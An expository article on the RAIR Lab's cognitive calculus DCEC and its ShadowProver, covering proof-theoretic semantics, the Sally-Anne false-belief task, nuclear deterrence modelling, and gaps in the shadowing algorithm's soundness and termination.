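*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* traces the rejection further back, to a proof Bringsjord published in 1985 against defining a possible world as a set of propositions that settles every question. The proof resembles Patrick Grim's slightly earlier argument against a set of all truths. If such a set existed, we could pick one truth in it, and for each subset there would be a separate truth about whether the chosen truth belongs to that subset. The set would then have at least as many members as subsets, but Georg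 Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members.

Menzel replied in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds* (1986) that one can keep the definition by giving up the power set axiom, which guarantees that the subsets of a set form a set. Grim defended Bringsjord's argument in *On Sets and Worlds*. According to *Possible Worlds and Paradoxes*, Menzel himself later derived the same paradox without the axiom, so Bringsjord's objection has held up well.

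However, this argument does not apply to Kripke's models, where a world can be any object. We can describe the detective's two-world model in a few lines without listing every proposition true in either world. Completeness proofs do use sets of formulas as worlds, but an ordinary formal language has fewer formulas than sets of formulas. It therefore has no distinct formula for each set, and Cantor's theorem produces no contradiction.

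The 2019 talk also includes an argument that inference is more basic than truth. In the usual semantics, a valuation satisfies "if φ then ψ" if and only if, if it satisfies φ, it satisfies ψ. This explanation itself uses "if", which the reasoner must already understand and no truth table defines. The point is correct, but anyone who applies an inference rule must also understand that if the premises are available, then the conclusion is, so the regress affects both accounts equally.

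The practical advantages are easier to defend. A designer can add a schema for a new operator, and the lab says ShadowProver can use it immediately. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took a similar approach when they added a counterfactual conditional to a quantified modal logic. The prover also doesn't have to search through possible worlds. Patkos, whose doctoral thesis develops a theory of knowledge within the event calculus, describes possible-worlds specifications as highly expressive but computationally demanding.

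A third advantage is that people can read the proofs. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, require a reasoner to explain itself in a verifiable and understandable way. But readability depends on the style of the proofs. The calculus in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications* uses natural deduction and also has models. The fragment of DCEC in the 2019 paper uses resolution, and Bringsjord and colleagues called resolution proofs impenetrable in 2006.

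### Rules that give no meaning

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", to show that inference rules alone do not guarantee a meaning. The first rule for tonk lets one infer "φ tonk ψ" from φ, for any ψ, and the second lets one infer ψ from "φ tonk ψ". Together they let one infer any statement from any other, such as "the moon is made of cheese" from "Moe owns the knife". No truth table fits both rules, because when φ is true and ψ is false, the first requires "φ tonk ψ" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

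Defenders of proof-theoretic semantics replied by restricting the rules. Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962 that a new symbol must be *conservative*, meaning that it allows no new inferences between formulas that do not contain it. Michael Dummett later spoke of *harmony*, meaning roughly that the elimination rules for a symbol should allow only conclusions already justified by the grounds its introduction rules require. "And" passes both tests, and "tonk" fails both.

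The lab publishes no such test for its schemata. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* permits any collection of schemata that are "natural" in the sense of natural deduction, and the rules for "tonk" have that form. The misprinted R10 shows the danger, since it makes every formula provable in the printed calculus.

"Intends" also fails Belnap's test, and not because of a misprint. R14 introduces intentions and R13 eliminates them, but R13 lets us infer more from an intention than R14's premises support. Together, the rules let us derive that an agent performs an action from the agent's recognized duty to perform it, though neither the premises nor the conclusion mentions intention. This holds even in the March 2017 version if the duty is to act at once.

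The lab could answer that harmony is a test for logical words such as "and", whereas "intends" describes agents. A new term in physics is supposed to yield new predictions, and that does not make it meaningless. This defends the rules well but weakens the proof-based semantics. If R13 makes a claim about agents, its truth depends on what agents do, and "intends" must have some meaning apart from R13 for us to judge the claim.

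### A semantics for belief alone

In the Delhi talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord began to define truth as well as list rules. They wanted to apply DCEC to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences satisfies certain reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Their aim was a "benevolent AI dictator" that merges the conflicting beliefs of many agents, which requires a way to tell which beliefs can be true together.

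The fragment they treated, C0, has basic statements, "not", "or" and belief. It has no moments, quantifiers or names. A *structure* S consists of a set of formulas without belief operators, Γ_S, and a function β_S that assigns a further structure to every agent. The definition of truth in a structure, S ⊨ φ, has four clauses:

1. If φ contains no belief operator, S ⊨ φ if and only if Γ_S ⊢ φ.
2. S ⊨ B(a, φ) if and only if β_S(a) ⊨ φ.
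3. S ⊨ ¬φ if and only if S ⊨ φ does not hold.
4. S ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if and only if S ⊨ φ or S ⊨ ψ.

In the storm story, the home agent's structure contains "storm" and Jo's does not, so the home agent believes that a storm is coming and Jo does not. The home agent's beliefs about Jo depend on a separate structure for her inside the home agent's own. These structures are made of formulas and proofs, but they work like models and can provide counterexamples. For example, if Γ_S is empty and the home agent's set contains "storm", then B(h, storm) is true and "storm" is not, so belief does not imply truth.

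The clauses conflict as printed in the slides. If Γ_S is empty, then "not storm" is false by clause 1, because the empty set does not prove it, and true by clause 3, because "storm" is not true. Under clause 3, an agent who has heard nothing about the weather believes that there is no storm. The natural repair is to apply clauses 3 and 4 only to formulas that contain a belief operator. Clause 3 would still apply to "Jo does not believe that a storm is coming", so the home agent would believe this unless it believed that she does. Agents in C0 therefore cannot be undecided about what other agents believe, whereas in the storm story the home agent had to work out that Jo had not heard.

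The talk includes two soundness results. The first is that resolution, which takes one disjunction containing χ and another containing ¬χ and joins what is left of them, preserves truth in a structure. The second is the same result inside an agent's beliefs, and the slides omit its proof as similar. The proof of the first covers structures where exactly one of χ and ¬χ is true and structures where neither is, but it leaves out structures where both are, which clause 1 allows when Γ_S is contradictory. If Γ_S contains both p and ¬p, for example, then "p or B(h, q)" and "¬p or B(j, q)" are both true, but "B(h, q) or B(j, q)" is false if neither agent believes q. Requiring the sets to be consistent removes this counterexample, but then no agent in C0 can have contradictory beliefs about the weather.

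Govindarajulu and Bringsjord only sketched the other operators. Intentions would have their own structures, independent of beliefs. Knowledge would be justified true belief, and whatever an agent knows would have to be derivable at the top level. This requirement accounts for truth, but the sketch has no separate component for justification, which they had found missing from possible-worlds semantics.

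They offered a definition of obligation that they labelled a solution "sort of": agent a ought to bring about ψ given φ if and only if, if a believes φ, then a knows that a intends ψ. Assuming that "if" has its ordinary meaning in classical logic, an agent who does not believe φ has every duty conditional on φ, including contradictory ones. An agent who believes φ but does not intend ψ has no duty to bring about ψ given φ. For example, if Jones believes that the patient needs the operation but does not intend to operate, he has no obligation to operate.

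### Soundness, completeness and consistency

Work outside the lab shows that a proof-based semantics can have substantial theorems. Tor Sandqvist's semantics for intuitionistic propositional logic, a relative of classical logic with stricter standards of proof, starts from sets of rules for basic statements. Pym reports that Gentzen's natural deduction system is sound and complete for it, and that completeness depends critically on the clause for "or". In Sandqvist's clause, "φ or ψ" holds if, however one extends the rules, every basic statement that follows from φ and also follows from ψ holds. C0 instead uses the truth-table clause, which requires φ or ψ to hold individually. That clause fits badly with truth as provability, since one can often prove a disjunction without being able to prove either half.

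DCEC has no comparable theorem. The slides list soundness and completeness for more operators as future work. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler left open whether their proof algorithm is sound and complete for a core set of rules. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024), the lab calls soundness and completeness "beyond scope" because its approach is purely proof-theoretic, and refers readers to an earlier work by Govindarajulu and others. As of October 2026 there appears to be no published proof of soundness, completeness or consistency for the full calculus. If the rules themselves define the meanings, soundness is trivial, because rules can only be unsound relative to an independent definition of truth, such as the one the talk began.

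Consistency matters on any account of meaning. With R10 corrected, the March 2017 rules can be proved consistent. The proof given here is not the lab's. Suppose we delete K, B, C, P and S from every formula, along with their agents and moments, so that K(a, t, φ) becomes φ, and replace every formula that begins with O, I or D with a falsehood. Each rule then becomes a valid step in first-order logic. R4 becomes "from φ, infer φ", while R13 and R14 now have a false premise, from which anything follows. A proof of a contradiction from no premises would therefore become a proof of one in first-order logic, which is consistent. The rules remain consistent when the event calculus is added as ordinary axioms, provided those axioms are consistent.

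This argument covers only the rules by themselves. It does not help with a scenario that contains a duty, because it turns the duty into a falsehood. Some such scenarios are inconsistent under the October 2017 version of R13, like the one where the home agent recognizes a duty to move a cup that it cannot move. Designers therefore have to check each scenario separately, and without a general theory of models they have to invent a method each time.

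The same gap affects the lab's ethical tests. One condition for double effect is that it should *not* be provable that the agent intends a bad effect. A prover that stops without finding a proof has not established this, and no algorithm can decide every such question in a logic this expressive. A model in which the premises are true and the agent does not intend the harm would show that no proof exists, if someone had first proved the rules sound for models of that kind.

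## The false-belief task and reasoning about other minds

Arkoudas and Bringsjord built the first cognitive calculus to analyse the false-belief task, in which psychologists tell small children a story about a marble and ask them a question about it. The right answer depends on a character's false belief, so a reasoner who confuses belief with fact will get it wrong.

### The test

A child watches two dolls, Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Most children over four say the basket. Younger children tend to say the box, where they know the marble is.

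Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of this type in 1983. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that autistic children pass at a later age than other children. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks* (Braüner, 2014) cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies with more than 4,000 children, in which the pattern held across countries and many variations of the task.

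The test works only if the belief is false. If the marble were still in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without considering what Sally believes. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) take success as evidence of a sophisticated and possibly uniquely human ability to predict what people do from the information they have, even when that information is wrong. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states *theory of mind*, and many conclude that it is limited or delayed in autism. The cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen are more cautious, and regard difficulties with planning and controlling one's actions as more fundamental.

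### Deriving where Sally will look

Arkoudas and Bringsjord wanted to describe "the logical competence of an agent capable of passing a false-belief task" (quoted in Braüner). They asked which principles such an agent needs, how deep and complex its reasoning must be, and whether a machine can do it. Ferres had already analyzed the same test in *A Formal Analysis of the False-Belief Task* (2002).

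The 2008 calculus has operators for seeing, knowing, believing and common knowledge, and they take an agent but no moment. B(a, φ) simply means that a believes φ. As in DCEC, *clipped(t, f, u)* means that some event between t and u terminates f. The axiom that matters most for the marble is A5, which is common knowledge and applies to every agent a, fluent f and pair of moments t and u:

B(a, holds(f, t)) ∧ B(a, t < u) ∧ ¬B(a, clipped(t, f, u)) → B(a, holds(f, u))

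Under A5, people who believe that something is the case keep believing it unless they believe something has ended it. Under DCEC's later rule R_B, Sally still believes on her return that the marble *was* in the basket when she left. A5 gives her the further belief that it is there now.

The proof below is a reconstruction around A5, not a copy of Arkoudas and Bringsjord's own. Sally puts the marble in the basket at moment 0 and leaves at 1, Anne moves it at 2, and Sally returns and looks for it at 3. Let b be the fluent "the marble is in the basket". The event facts are:

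- *happens(action(sally, put(marble, basket)), 0)*, and this event initiates b.
- *happens(action(anne, move(marble, box)), 2)*, and this event terminates b and initiates "the marble is in the box".

From these facts the event calculus derives that the marble is in the basket at 1 and in the box at 3. The proof about Sally, with P for seeing, runs as follows:

1. P(sally, holds(b, 1)). Given: she sees the marble in the basket as she leaves.
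2. K(sally, holds(b, 1)). From 1, since agents know what they see.
3. B(sally, holds(b, 1)). From 2, since agents believe what they know.
4. B(sally, 1 < 3). Given.
5. ¬B(sally, clipped(1, b, 3)). Given: she does not believe that anything took the marble out of the basket while she was away.
6. B(sally, holds(b, 3)). From 3, 4 and 5, by A5.
7. If Sally looks for the marble at 3 and believes that it is in the basket, she searches the basket. Given.
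8. *happens(action(sally, search(basket)), 3)*. From 6 and 7, since she does look for it.

Line 6 attributes to Sally a belief that the event facts contradict, but this creates no inconsistency, because *holds(b, 3)* occurs only inside the belief operator. The proof never uses Anne's move. Braüner points out that the marble's actual position is irrelevant to his own proof too, so a child who answers "the box" has relied on that position, which Sally doesn't know.

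Line 7 has to be a premise because no schema in DCEC's printed lists lets a prover infer a search for a marble from a belief about it. Braüner's proof ends with Sally's belief and does not derive the search.

### What Sally does not believe

Line 5 is harder to justify than it looks, because classical logic does not let us infer that Sally lacks a belief from the absence of a proof that she has it. Braüner writes that Arkoudas and Bringsjord's prover uses classical logic, so they needed either a premise like line 5 or a principle from which to derive it.

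Braüner supplies such a principle. He assumes that Sally can come to believe that somebody moved the marble only by seeing it happen. She was out of the room, so she has no such belief. He admits that the assumption is arguable and depends on the scenario, and it would fail if a friend could tell Sally what Anne had done. Stenning and van Lambalgen treat the story as a logic program, which counts a statement as false when it cannot derive it. Line 5 then follows because nothing in the program gives Sally a reason to believe otherwise, and it would no longer follow if the program included a friend who told her.

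In a talk, Thomas Bolander (2016), a logician at the Technical University of Denmark, proposed supplying even less, so that the formalization of a false-belief story would consist only of its formalized actions. His paper *Seeing is Believing* uses dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a state of the story as a possible-worlds model like the detective's. An action has a similar structure, which records what each agent thinks may be happening. When Anne moves the marble, Sally thinks nothing is happening. Combining this action with the old state gives a new one, in which Sally still believes that the marble is in the basket. Someone still has to specify who notices what, but that is easier to work out from the story than a list of the things Sally does not believe. For the RAIR Lab, the method's disadvantage is that it depends on possible worlds.

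The 2008 calculus also produces a contradiction if the story continues one more moment. At moment 4, Sally finds the basket empty and concludes that somebody took the marble while she was away. Since the operator B has no argument for the moment, the theory contains both line 5 and its denial. DCEC adds moments to its operators, so Sally can lack the belief at 3 and have it at 4. But R_B then causes the same problem as it did for the agent watching the trolley, because Sally keeps her belief that the marble was in the basket at 3 alongside her new belief that it was already gone by then.

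### Proofs as programs

Arkoudas and Bringsjord implemented the calculus as an interactive theorem prover, in which a person directs the proof while the machine carries out the steps and rejects any that the rules do not allow. Arkoudas had developed the underlying technique in his 2000 doctoral thesis on *denotational proof languages*. In these languages, a proof is a program that either returns the formula it proves or stops with an error. The program keeps a list of the formulas established so far, called the *assumption base*, and each rule checks that its premises are on the list. Athena, the system that Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello used for Horty's deontic logic in 2005, works this way.

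Since proofs are programs, we can name a sequence of proof steps and reuse it as a *method*. Lines 1 to 3 above, for instance, condense eight steps. With DCEC's schemata, we have to state R1, bring it out of common knowledge with R3 and R4, and apply it to what Sally sees by modus ponens, then do the same with R2. A single method can carry out all eight steps for any agent and formula. A badly written method may fail to find a proof, but it cannot prove anything the rules don't allow, because each of its steps still applies those rules.

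In *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord attribute their automation to "general-purpose inference methods". They say they focused on mechanized proofs, not on theorems about the logic, which may be one reason the later calculus still has no general proof of soundness or completeness. People supplied the story's facts, the axioms and the methods, but it is less clear how much of the marble proof the methods then found without help. Braüner notes that the 2008 paper and its expanded 2009 version, *Propositional Attitudes and Causation*, describe the implementation only briefly and do not include a full formalization.

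The 2009 paper adds another way to automate the calculus, by encoding it in first-order logic with sorts so that standard provers can work on it. The "excruciatingly slow" method in the 2017 paper was an encoding of this general kind, and the RAIR Lab later built ShadowProver as an alternative. The lab also lists a set of proof tools inspired by Athena, connected with Joshua Taylor's doctoral dissertation and still in development. Bolander's table of programs that handle false-belief tasks includes the 2008 system under the name Edd Hifeng, its avatar in the online world Second Life.

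### Competence and development

Lines 1 to 8 do not explain why a five-year-old passes the test when a three-year-old who watched the same dolls fails it, so the proof cannot settle how children acquire the ability. This is a limit of the question rather than a mistake, because Arkoudas and Bringsjord set out to describe competence. Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis addressed acquisition in a 2007 paper that Arkoudas and Bringsjord cite. They proposed that a simple associative learning mechanism teaches the child to shift attention appropriately when predicting what others will do, and they built a model of it in a cognitive architecture called Polyscheme.

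Children who fail the task tend to name the marble's real location rather than guess at random. Braüner (2020), in *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, derives these answers with logically correct rules by supposing that the child reasons from his or her own perspective instead of Sally's. He concludes that the children misinterpret the question but reason correctly from that misinterpretation. The event calculus inside Arkoudas and Bringsjord's system fits this account, although they did not use it that way. If we drop the belief operators and ask where the marble is at time 3, the event facts yield "the box", which is what the younger children say.

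Braüner mainly criticizes the 2008 rules for not representing the change of perspective that the test requires. He uses a logic in which one can temporarily adopt another standpoint. In his example, alcohol is forbidden in Abu Dhabi, and wherever alcohol is forbidden, so is sake. We imagine being in Abu Dhabi, conclude that sake is forbidden, then return to our own standpoint and conclude that sake is forbidden in Abu Dhabi. Similarly, the child imagines being Sally, reasons about the marble, and returns with a conclusion about what Sally believes.

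This difference corresponds to an old dispute in psychology. According to *theory-theory*, we understand other people by applying general laws about minds, much as we apply rough laws about falling objects. According to *simulation theory*, we put ourselves in their place. A5 reads naturally as one of theory-theory's general laws, while Braüner's rule is a form of simulation. Both give the answer "the basket", so we cannot tell from a child's correct answer which theory is right.

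Braüner suggests how a logical analysis might be tested against data. In another false-belief task, an experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube that turns out to contain pencils, and asks either what the child's mother would think is inside or what the child thought before the tube was opened. The answers to the two questions have exactly the same proof, although one concerns another person and the other an earlier time. One would therefore expect similar scores and reaction times, and a difference would need an explanation. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's question about the depth of the required reasoning could be studied in the same way, for instance by comparing proof lengths with children's errors.

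In one respect, the 2008 calculus is also a more realistic model of children than its successor, DCEC. Braüner reports that Arkoudas and Bringsjord designed its rules specifically to avoid logical omniscience, but DCEC reintroduced it with R_B.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In a variant of the test, Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her. Anne still expects Sally to look in the basket, but to work this out the child has to attribute to Anne a false belief about Sally's belief. Researchers count these levels differently. Bolander counts only the beliefs that the child attributes, so the original test is first-order, and he rates Edd Hifeng as limited to that level. Bringsjord and colleagues, in their later work on nuclear strategy, also count the child's own belief and call the original test second-order.

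Depth alone does not make reasoning about beliefs difficult, because common knowledge supports any number of levels. In 2019, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord showed an automated proof about a host who displays his wealth in front of a man called Robert. It assumes common knowledge that whoever displays wealth is wealthy and that Robert sees the display. The prover derived that Robert believes the host is wealthy, that the host believes that Robert believes this, and that Robert believes that the host believes that Robert believes it. Stories like the one about the window are harder because the characters have seen different things, and each belief has to come from what its holder saw. *Seeing is Believing* includes a second-order task, and *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* (2019) reports that ShadowProver can handle the test at any finite level.

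In *Nuclear deterrence and the logic of deliberative mindreading*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) applied the same approach to governments, using four agents as idealized representatives of the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia. They argue that strategy among such agents quickly involves fifth-order beliefs, such as Iran's belief that the United States believes that Israel believes that Iran believes that Russia believes that sanctions will fail.

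They model the confrontation in four increasingly detailed ways. The first two models have a fixed structure, so a user can only adjust parameter values. Their agents do not reason about one another's beliefs. The third adds such reasoning by specifying the model in the lab's logic. To make a prediction, a user writes the initial situation as a set of formulas Γ and the outcome as a formula φ, then tries to prove φ from Γ.

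Their main result concerns a small scenario with five moments. From suppositions they consider reasonable, they sketch a proof that severe American economic sanctions will not deter Iran from working towards the capability for a massive first strike against Israel. They add that if Iran has irrational beliefs, deterrence can fail whatever the United States does.

As in the story of the marble, the prediction depends on beliefs that the modeller supplies. Anyone who watches the dolls can see what Sally saw, but analysts disagree about what Iran's leaders believe about American intentions, and a proof that assumes one answer does not make that answer more likely. The proof can still be useful in an argument, because a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise and can say which. Bringsjord and colleagues claim that their framework has eight advantages over existing approaches,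 including game theory, and ultimately want American defence and intelligence officials to use it to foresee possible futures. That would require a reliable source of premises, which the calculus's rules do not provide.

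## ShadowProver and the shadowing algorithm

ShadowProver is the RAIR Lab's main automated prover for DCEC. It takes a set of premises Γ and a goal φ and searches for a proof of φ without the human direction that Arkoudas and Bringsjord's 2008 interactive prover needed. Programmers have spent decades improving first-order provers, and the lab wanted to use one instead of writing a modal prover from scratch.

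### Two ways to reuse a first-order prover

In their 2019 paper on theorem proving for ethics, Govindarajulu and colleagues discuss two straightforward ways of doing this and reject both.

One approach is to treat "knows" and "believes" as ordinary predicates. The first-order prover can then handle the whole proof at full speed, but it may replace a name inside a belief with another name for the same thing, so the detective's three true premises lead to a contradiction.

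The other method is to encode the whole proof system as data. Each DCEC formula becomes a name for an object, and a single predicate, *Derivable*, applies to these objects. The rule R4, by which agents know only truths, becomes an ordinary first-order statement: for all a, t and f, if *Derivable(knows(a, t, f))*, then *Derivable(f)*. The statement that Moe is the knife's owner is also an object, so the prover can use it only where the encoded rules allow. This method is accurate, but the prover's special techniques for connectives, quantifiers and equality don't work on encoded formulas, where "and" is a function symbol like *owner*. The prover has to make each elementary step by applying the encoded rules. The 2019 paper says only that this "can be inefficient", and neither it nor the 2017 paper gives timings.

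### Hiding the modal formulas

Shadowing lets the first-order prover work on real first-order formulas and keeps the modal ones out of its reach. Govindarajulu and colleagues assign every formula a level:

- Level 0: purely propositional formulas, such as *Rainy*.
- Level 1: formulas with predicates or quantifiers, such as *Sleepy(jack)*.
- Level 2: formulas with a modal operator, such as K(a, t, *Sleepy(jack)*).

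*Atomizing* a formula means assigning it a unique symbol with no internal structure. *Shadowing* a formula to level 1 replaces each modal operator, together with everything inside it, with such a symbol. Shadowing to level 0 also replaces the predicates and quantifiers. For example, the formula "*Rainy* and *Sleepy(jack)* and K(a, t, *Sleepy(jack)*)" becomes "*Rainy* and *Sleepy(jack)* and p" at level 1 and "*Rainy* and q and p" at level 0. The symbol p contains no reference to *jack*, so a first-order prover cannot connect it with *Sleepy(jack)*. When modal operators are nested, as in "a knows that b believes", a single symbol replaces the whole formula.

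### The fragment C¹

The 2019 paper states the algorithm for a small part of DCEC called C¹. It consists of first-order logic with a fixed, finite set of agents, an ordered series of moments and three operators. B and O stand for belief and dyadic obligation, as before. G(a, t, ψ) means that agent a has ψ as a goal at t. This operator is not among the eight in the 2017 grammar and takes the place of intention. There are three rules:

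- **I_R** is ordinary resolution on two disjunctions, whose cancelling parts need only match after some substitution for the variables.
- **I_B** is resolution inside an agent's beliefs. If a believes one disjunction at t1 and the other at t2, then a believes the result at any moment no earlier than either.
- **I_O** lets one infer G(a, ψ) from B(a, φ) and B(a, O(a, φ, ψ)). The printed rule leaves out the moments.

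Unlike R14, the rule that turns duties into intentions in the full calculus, I_O does not require the duty to be real, so an agent that only thinks it has a duty still acquires the goal. No rule in C¹ leads from a goal to an act, so C¹ avoids the contradictions that R13 causes. Jones can recognize his duty to operate, have the operation as a goal and still not operate.

Govindarajulu and colleagues derived their requirements for such a logic from the doctrine of double effect. C¹ meets three of them. It represents several kinds of mental state, attaches a time to each, and has quantifiers, which are needed to compare actions and rank them by their consequences. It does not represent agents' beliefs about themselves as themselves. Govindarajulu and colleagues also want the reasoner to handle simple arithmetic and causation, and to find the most ethical action available as well as check a proposed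 one.

### The loop

The algorithm alternates between a first-order prover and the modal rules:

1. Shadow all the premises in Γ and the goal φ to level 1, and pass them to the first-order prover.
2. If it finds a proof, return the proof and stop.
3. Otherwise, add to Γ whatever follows by any modal rule that applies.
4. Reason forward inside each modal context, such as everything John believes, by running the algorithm recursively on its contents. Add the results to Γ as further beliefs.
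5. If steps 3 and 4 added nothing new, return "fail" and stop.
6. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the larger Γ.

The first-order prover is SNARK, from the research institute SRI. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose it because programmers can extend it with rewrite rules and with *procedural attachments*, code that computes values the prover would otherwise have to derive. SNARK also comes with theories of simple arithmetic and lists.

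The detective example needs the rules of the full calculus, because C¹ has no operator for knowledge. Let p stand for "she knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" and q for "she knows that Moe is the killer". SNARK receives p, ¬q and *Moe = owner(knife)*. It can still substitute one name for the other, but neither name occurs in p or ¬q. All three premises hold when p is true, q is false and Moe is the owner of the knife, so there is no contradiction to find.

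In step 3, R4 adds *Killer(owner(knife))*, because whatever the detective knows is true. On the next call, SNARK can combine this with the identity and prove *Killer(Moe)*. The prover does not conclude that the detective knows who the killer is.

Suppose we add K(a, *Moe = owner(knife)*), meaning that she has traced the knife to Moe. In step 4, the algorithm works on a smaller problem that contains only what she knows. There the identity and *Killer(owner(knife))* are both ordinary first-order formulas, so SNARK can prove *Killer(Moe)*, and the loop adds K(a, *Killer(Moe)*) to Γ. This formula's shadow is q, which contradicts ¬q. This time the contradiction is correct, because an agent who knows both facts and everything her knowledge implies also knows that Moe is the killer.

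The 2019 paper has a smaller example, written for the prover's Python interface. The premises are that John believes he is happy and that he believes he is smiling, and the goal is that he believes he is happy and smiling. Shadowing replaces these three formulas with unrelated symbols, so SNARK's first attempt fails. Inside John's beliefs, "happy" and "smiling" are ordinary formulas that together imply "happy and smiling". In one pass through the modal rules, the loop adds this conjunction as a belief of John's. Shadowing gives the new belief the same symbol as the goal, so the second attempt succeeds.

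Even this example uses more than the three rules of C¹. Resolution only cancels matching parts of disjunctions, so it can't derive "happy and smiling" from "happy" and "smiling". The library presumably relies on a broader rule such as R_B, by which agents believe whatever their beliefs prove. But that rule allows infinitely many conclusions, including "happy or rainy" and "happy and happy", and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to choose among them. A working program has to use the goal to choose.

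### Whether a proof is correct

A short argument nearly shows that the algorithm is sound. (The arguments and counterexamples in this part and the next two are not the lab's.) Suppose SNARK proves the shadow of φ from the shadows of Γ. If we put each modal formula back in place of its symbol throughout the proof, every step remains valid, because the validity of a first-order step does not depend on what its atoms mean. The modal rules add only formulas that follow from Γ, so φ also follows from Γ.

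This argument breaks down when a quantifier outside an operator governs a variable inside it. Consider two statements:

- There is an x such that the detective believes that x is the killer.
- For every x, the detective believes that x is the killer.

The first statement describes an ordinary suspicion, and the second describes someone who suspects everyone. Both contain the modal part B(a, t, *Killer(x)*), which shadowing replaces with the symbol p. The shadows are "there is an x such that p" and "for every x, p". Since p does not mention x, both amount to p, and SNARK will prove the second from the first. This false proof depends on both statements using the same variable. If the second used y in place of x, the two modal parts would receive different symbols and the proof would fail.

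The paper's formal definition of shadowing differs slightly from its prose. The definition replaces every part whose level is above 1, including the whole of "there is an x such that the detective believes that x is the killer". The two statements then receive different symbols, which blocks the false proof. But the definition also replaces the whole of "if the store is crowded, the car agent believes that something is unusual", so SNARK cannot apply that conditional to a crowded store. The prose, which uses "modal atoms", and the algorithm sketch on the RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page both keep the conditional usable but allow the false proof. Replacing a quantified formula as a whole only when its variable occurs inside an operator would fix both problems. The Java program may already do something like this, but the published descriptions do not include it.

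### What the loop misses

A prover can be sound and still miss proofs. The loop, followed exactly as printed, misses a simple one in C¹. Take the car agent c and three premises, leaving out the moments:

1. *crowded*
2. *crowded* → B(c, *unusual*)
3. B(c, O(c, *unusual*, *check*))

The first two premises imply, by I_R, that the agent believes something is unusual. I_O then gives it the goal of checking the weather. But SNARK receives *crowded*, "*crowded* → p" and q, and cannot prove r, the symbol for the goal. I_O needs B(c, *unusual*), which is not in Γ because the program only used SNARK to try to prove r. No modal rule applies, Γ does not grow, and the loop returns "fail". To find this proof, the program must also use SNARK to try to prove the premises of the modal rules.

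General statements about beliefs cause more trouble. Suppose the detective watches everybody she suspects, and she suspects Moe. It follows that she watches Moe, but SNARK cannot draw this conclusion because "she suspects x" and "she suspects Moe" have unrelated symbols. A designer can add the instance "if she suspects Moe, she watches Moe", but doing so for every person and every rule is laborious, and moral principles tend to have this general form. A modal rule that fills in names before shadowing would be a better solution.

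Shadowing also blocks some harmless substitutions of one name for another. If Moe believes that it is raining and Moe is the owner of the knife, then the owner of the knife believes that it is raining. The names here refer to the believer and are not part of what is believed. But SNARK cannot make the substitution, because shadowing replaces the whole formula, including the agent and the moment, with a single symbol.

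The event calculus poses a different problem because the loop never removes formulas from Γ, whereas a second throw of the switch should cancel an earlier conclusion about the trolley. In their trolley simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord included axioms in Γ that describe what events leave unchanged. Adding an event to the story requires changing these axioms before running the prover again.

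### When the loop stops

The loop returns a proof when SNARK finds one and "fail" when the modal rules have nothing to add, but in many cases it never stops. Step 1 relies on the first-order prover to report failure whenever no proof exists, and no program can do this for every first-order problem. If SNARK searches forever on the first call, the loop never reaches the modal rules, even if a single modal step would complete the proof. A practical version has to limit the time for each call and return to unfinished searches later. The published algorithm does not specify such limits.

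Γ can also grow without end. I_B lets beliefs persist to every later moment, and C¹ has infinitely many moments. Even at a single moment, an agent who believes that Adam is human and that every human's mother is human will also believe that Adam's mother is human, that his grandmother is human, and so on. If the goal does not follow from these premises, the loop keeps running. With a time limit, "fail" means only that the prover found no proof within the limit.

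### What the lab proved and measured

The lab does not seem to have published the soundness and completeness proofs that it left for future work in 2019, or a theorem that would justify the word "exact" in the title of the library's 2017 release, *ShadowProver: A Fast and Exact Prover for Higher-order Modal Logic*.

*Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu 2019) presents a more general version of the algorithm, ShadowReasoner, with an accompanying theorem. ShadowReasoner splits the rules of any logic into those that a first-order prover can carry out after shadowing and the rest, then alternates between the two. The theorem is that if a program can check the rules of a logic, then every inference in that logic has a corresponding first-order inference. It follows from the fact that first-order logic can simulate any computer program. The theorem is a good reason to believe that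 the slow method works, since that method encodes a proof system in first-order logic. It does not imply that the loop finds the corresponding proof, or that the loop's own proofs are correct.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also give two running times for the story of Robert at the dinner party. A first-order proof that his drink is an aperitif took about 0.1 milliseconds. The other proofs, apparently those about what Robert and his host believe about each other's beliefs, took about 0.9 seconds, some 9,000 times as long. The checks on the 2017 trolley problems each took less than a second. These times are short enough for a demonstration, but they come from a few small problems that the lab chose itself, so they are little evidence of how the time grows with more premises.

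The usual remedy is a shared set of test problems, such as QMLTP, which Thomas Raths and Jens Otten published for quantified modal logic in 2012. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer an objection about QMLTP by saying that their goals and systems are very different. Their operators have agents, moments and, for obligation, formulas attached, and any of these can be a complex expression, so QMLTP would not test the whole of DCEC. They also argue that the standard translation of modal logic into classical logic, by way of possible worlds, applies only to propositional logics. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) is evidence against this, since it translates first-order modal problems into classical first-order and higher-order logic, runs several provers on the results and compares them with provers built for modal logic. When two provers disagree about a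 problem, one of them may be wrong, so this kind of comparison would have a good chance of catching the false proof about the detective's suspicions.

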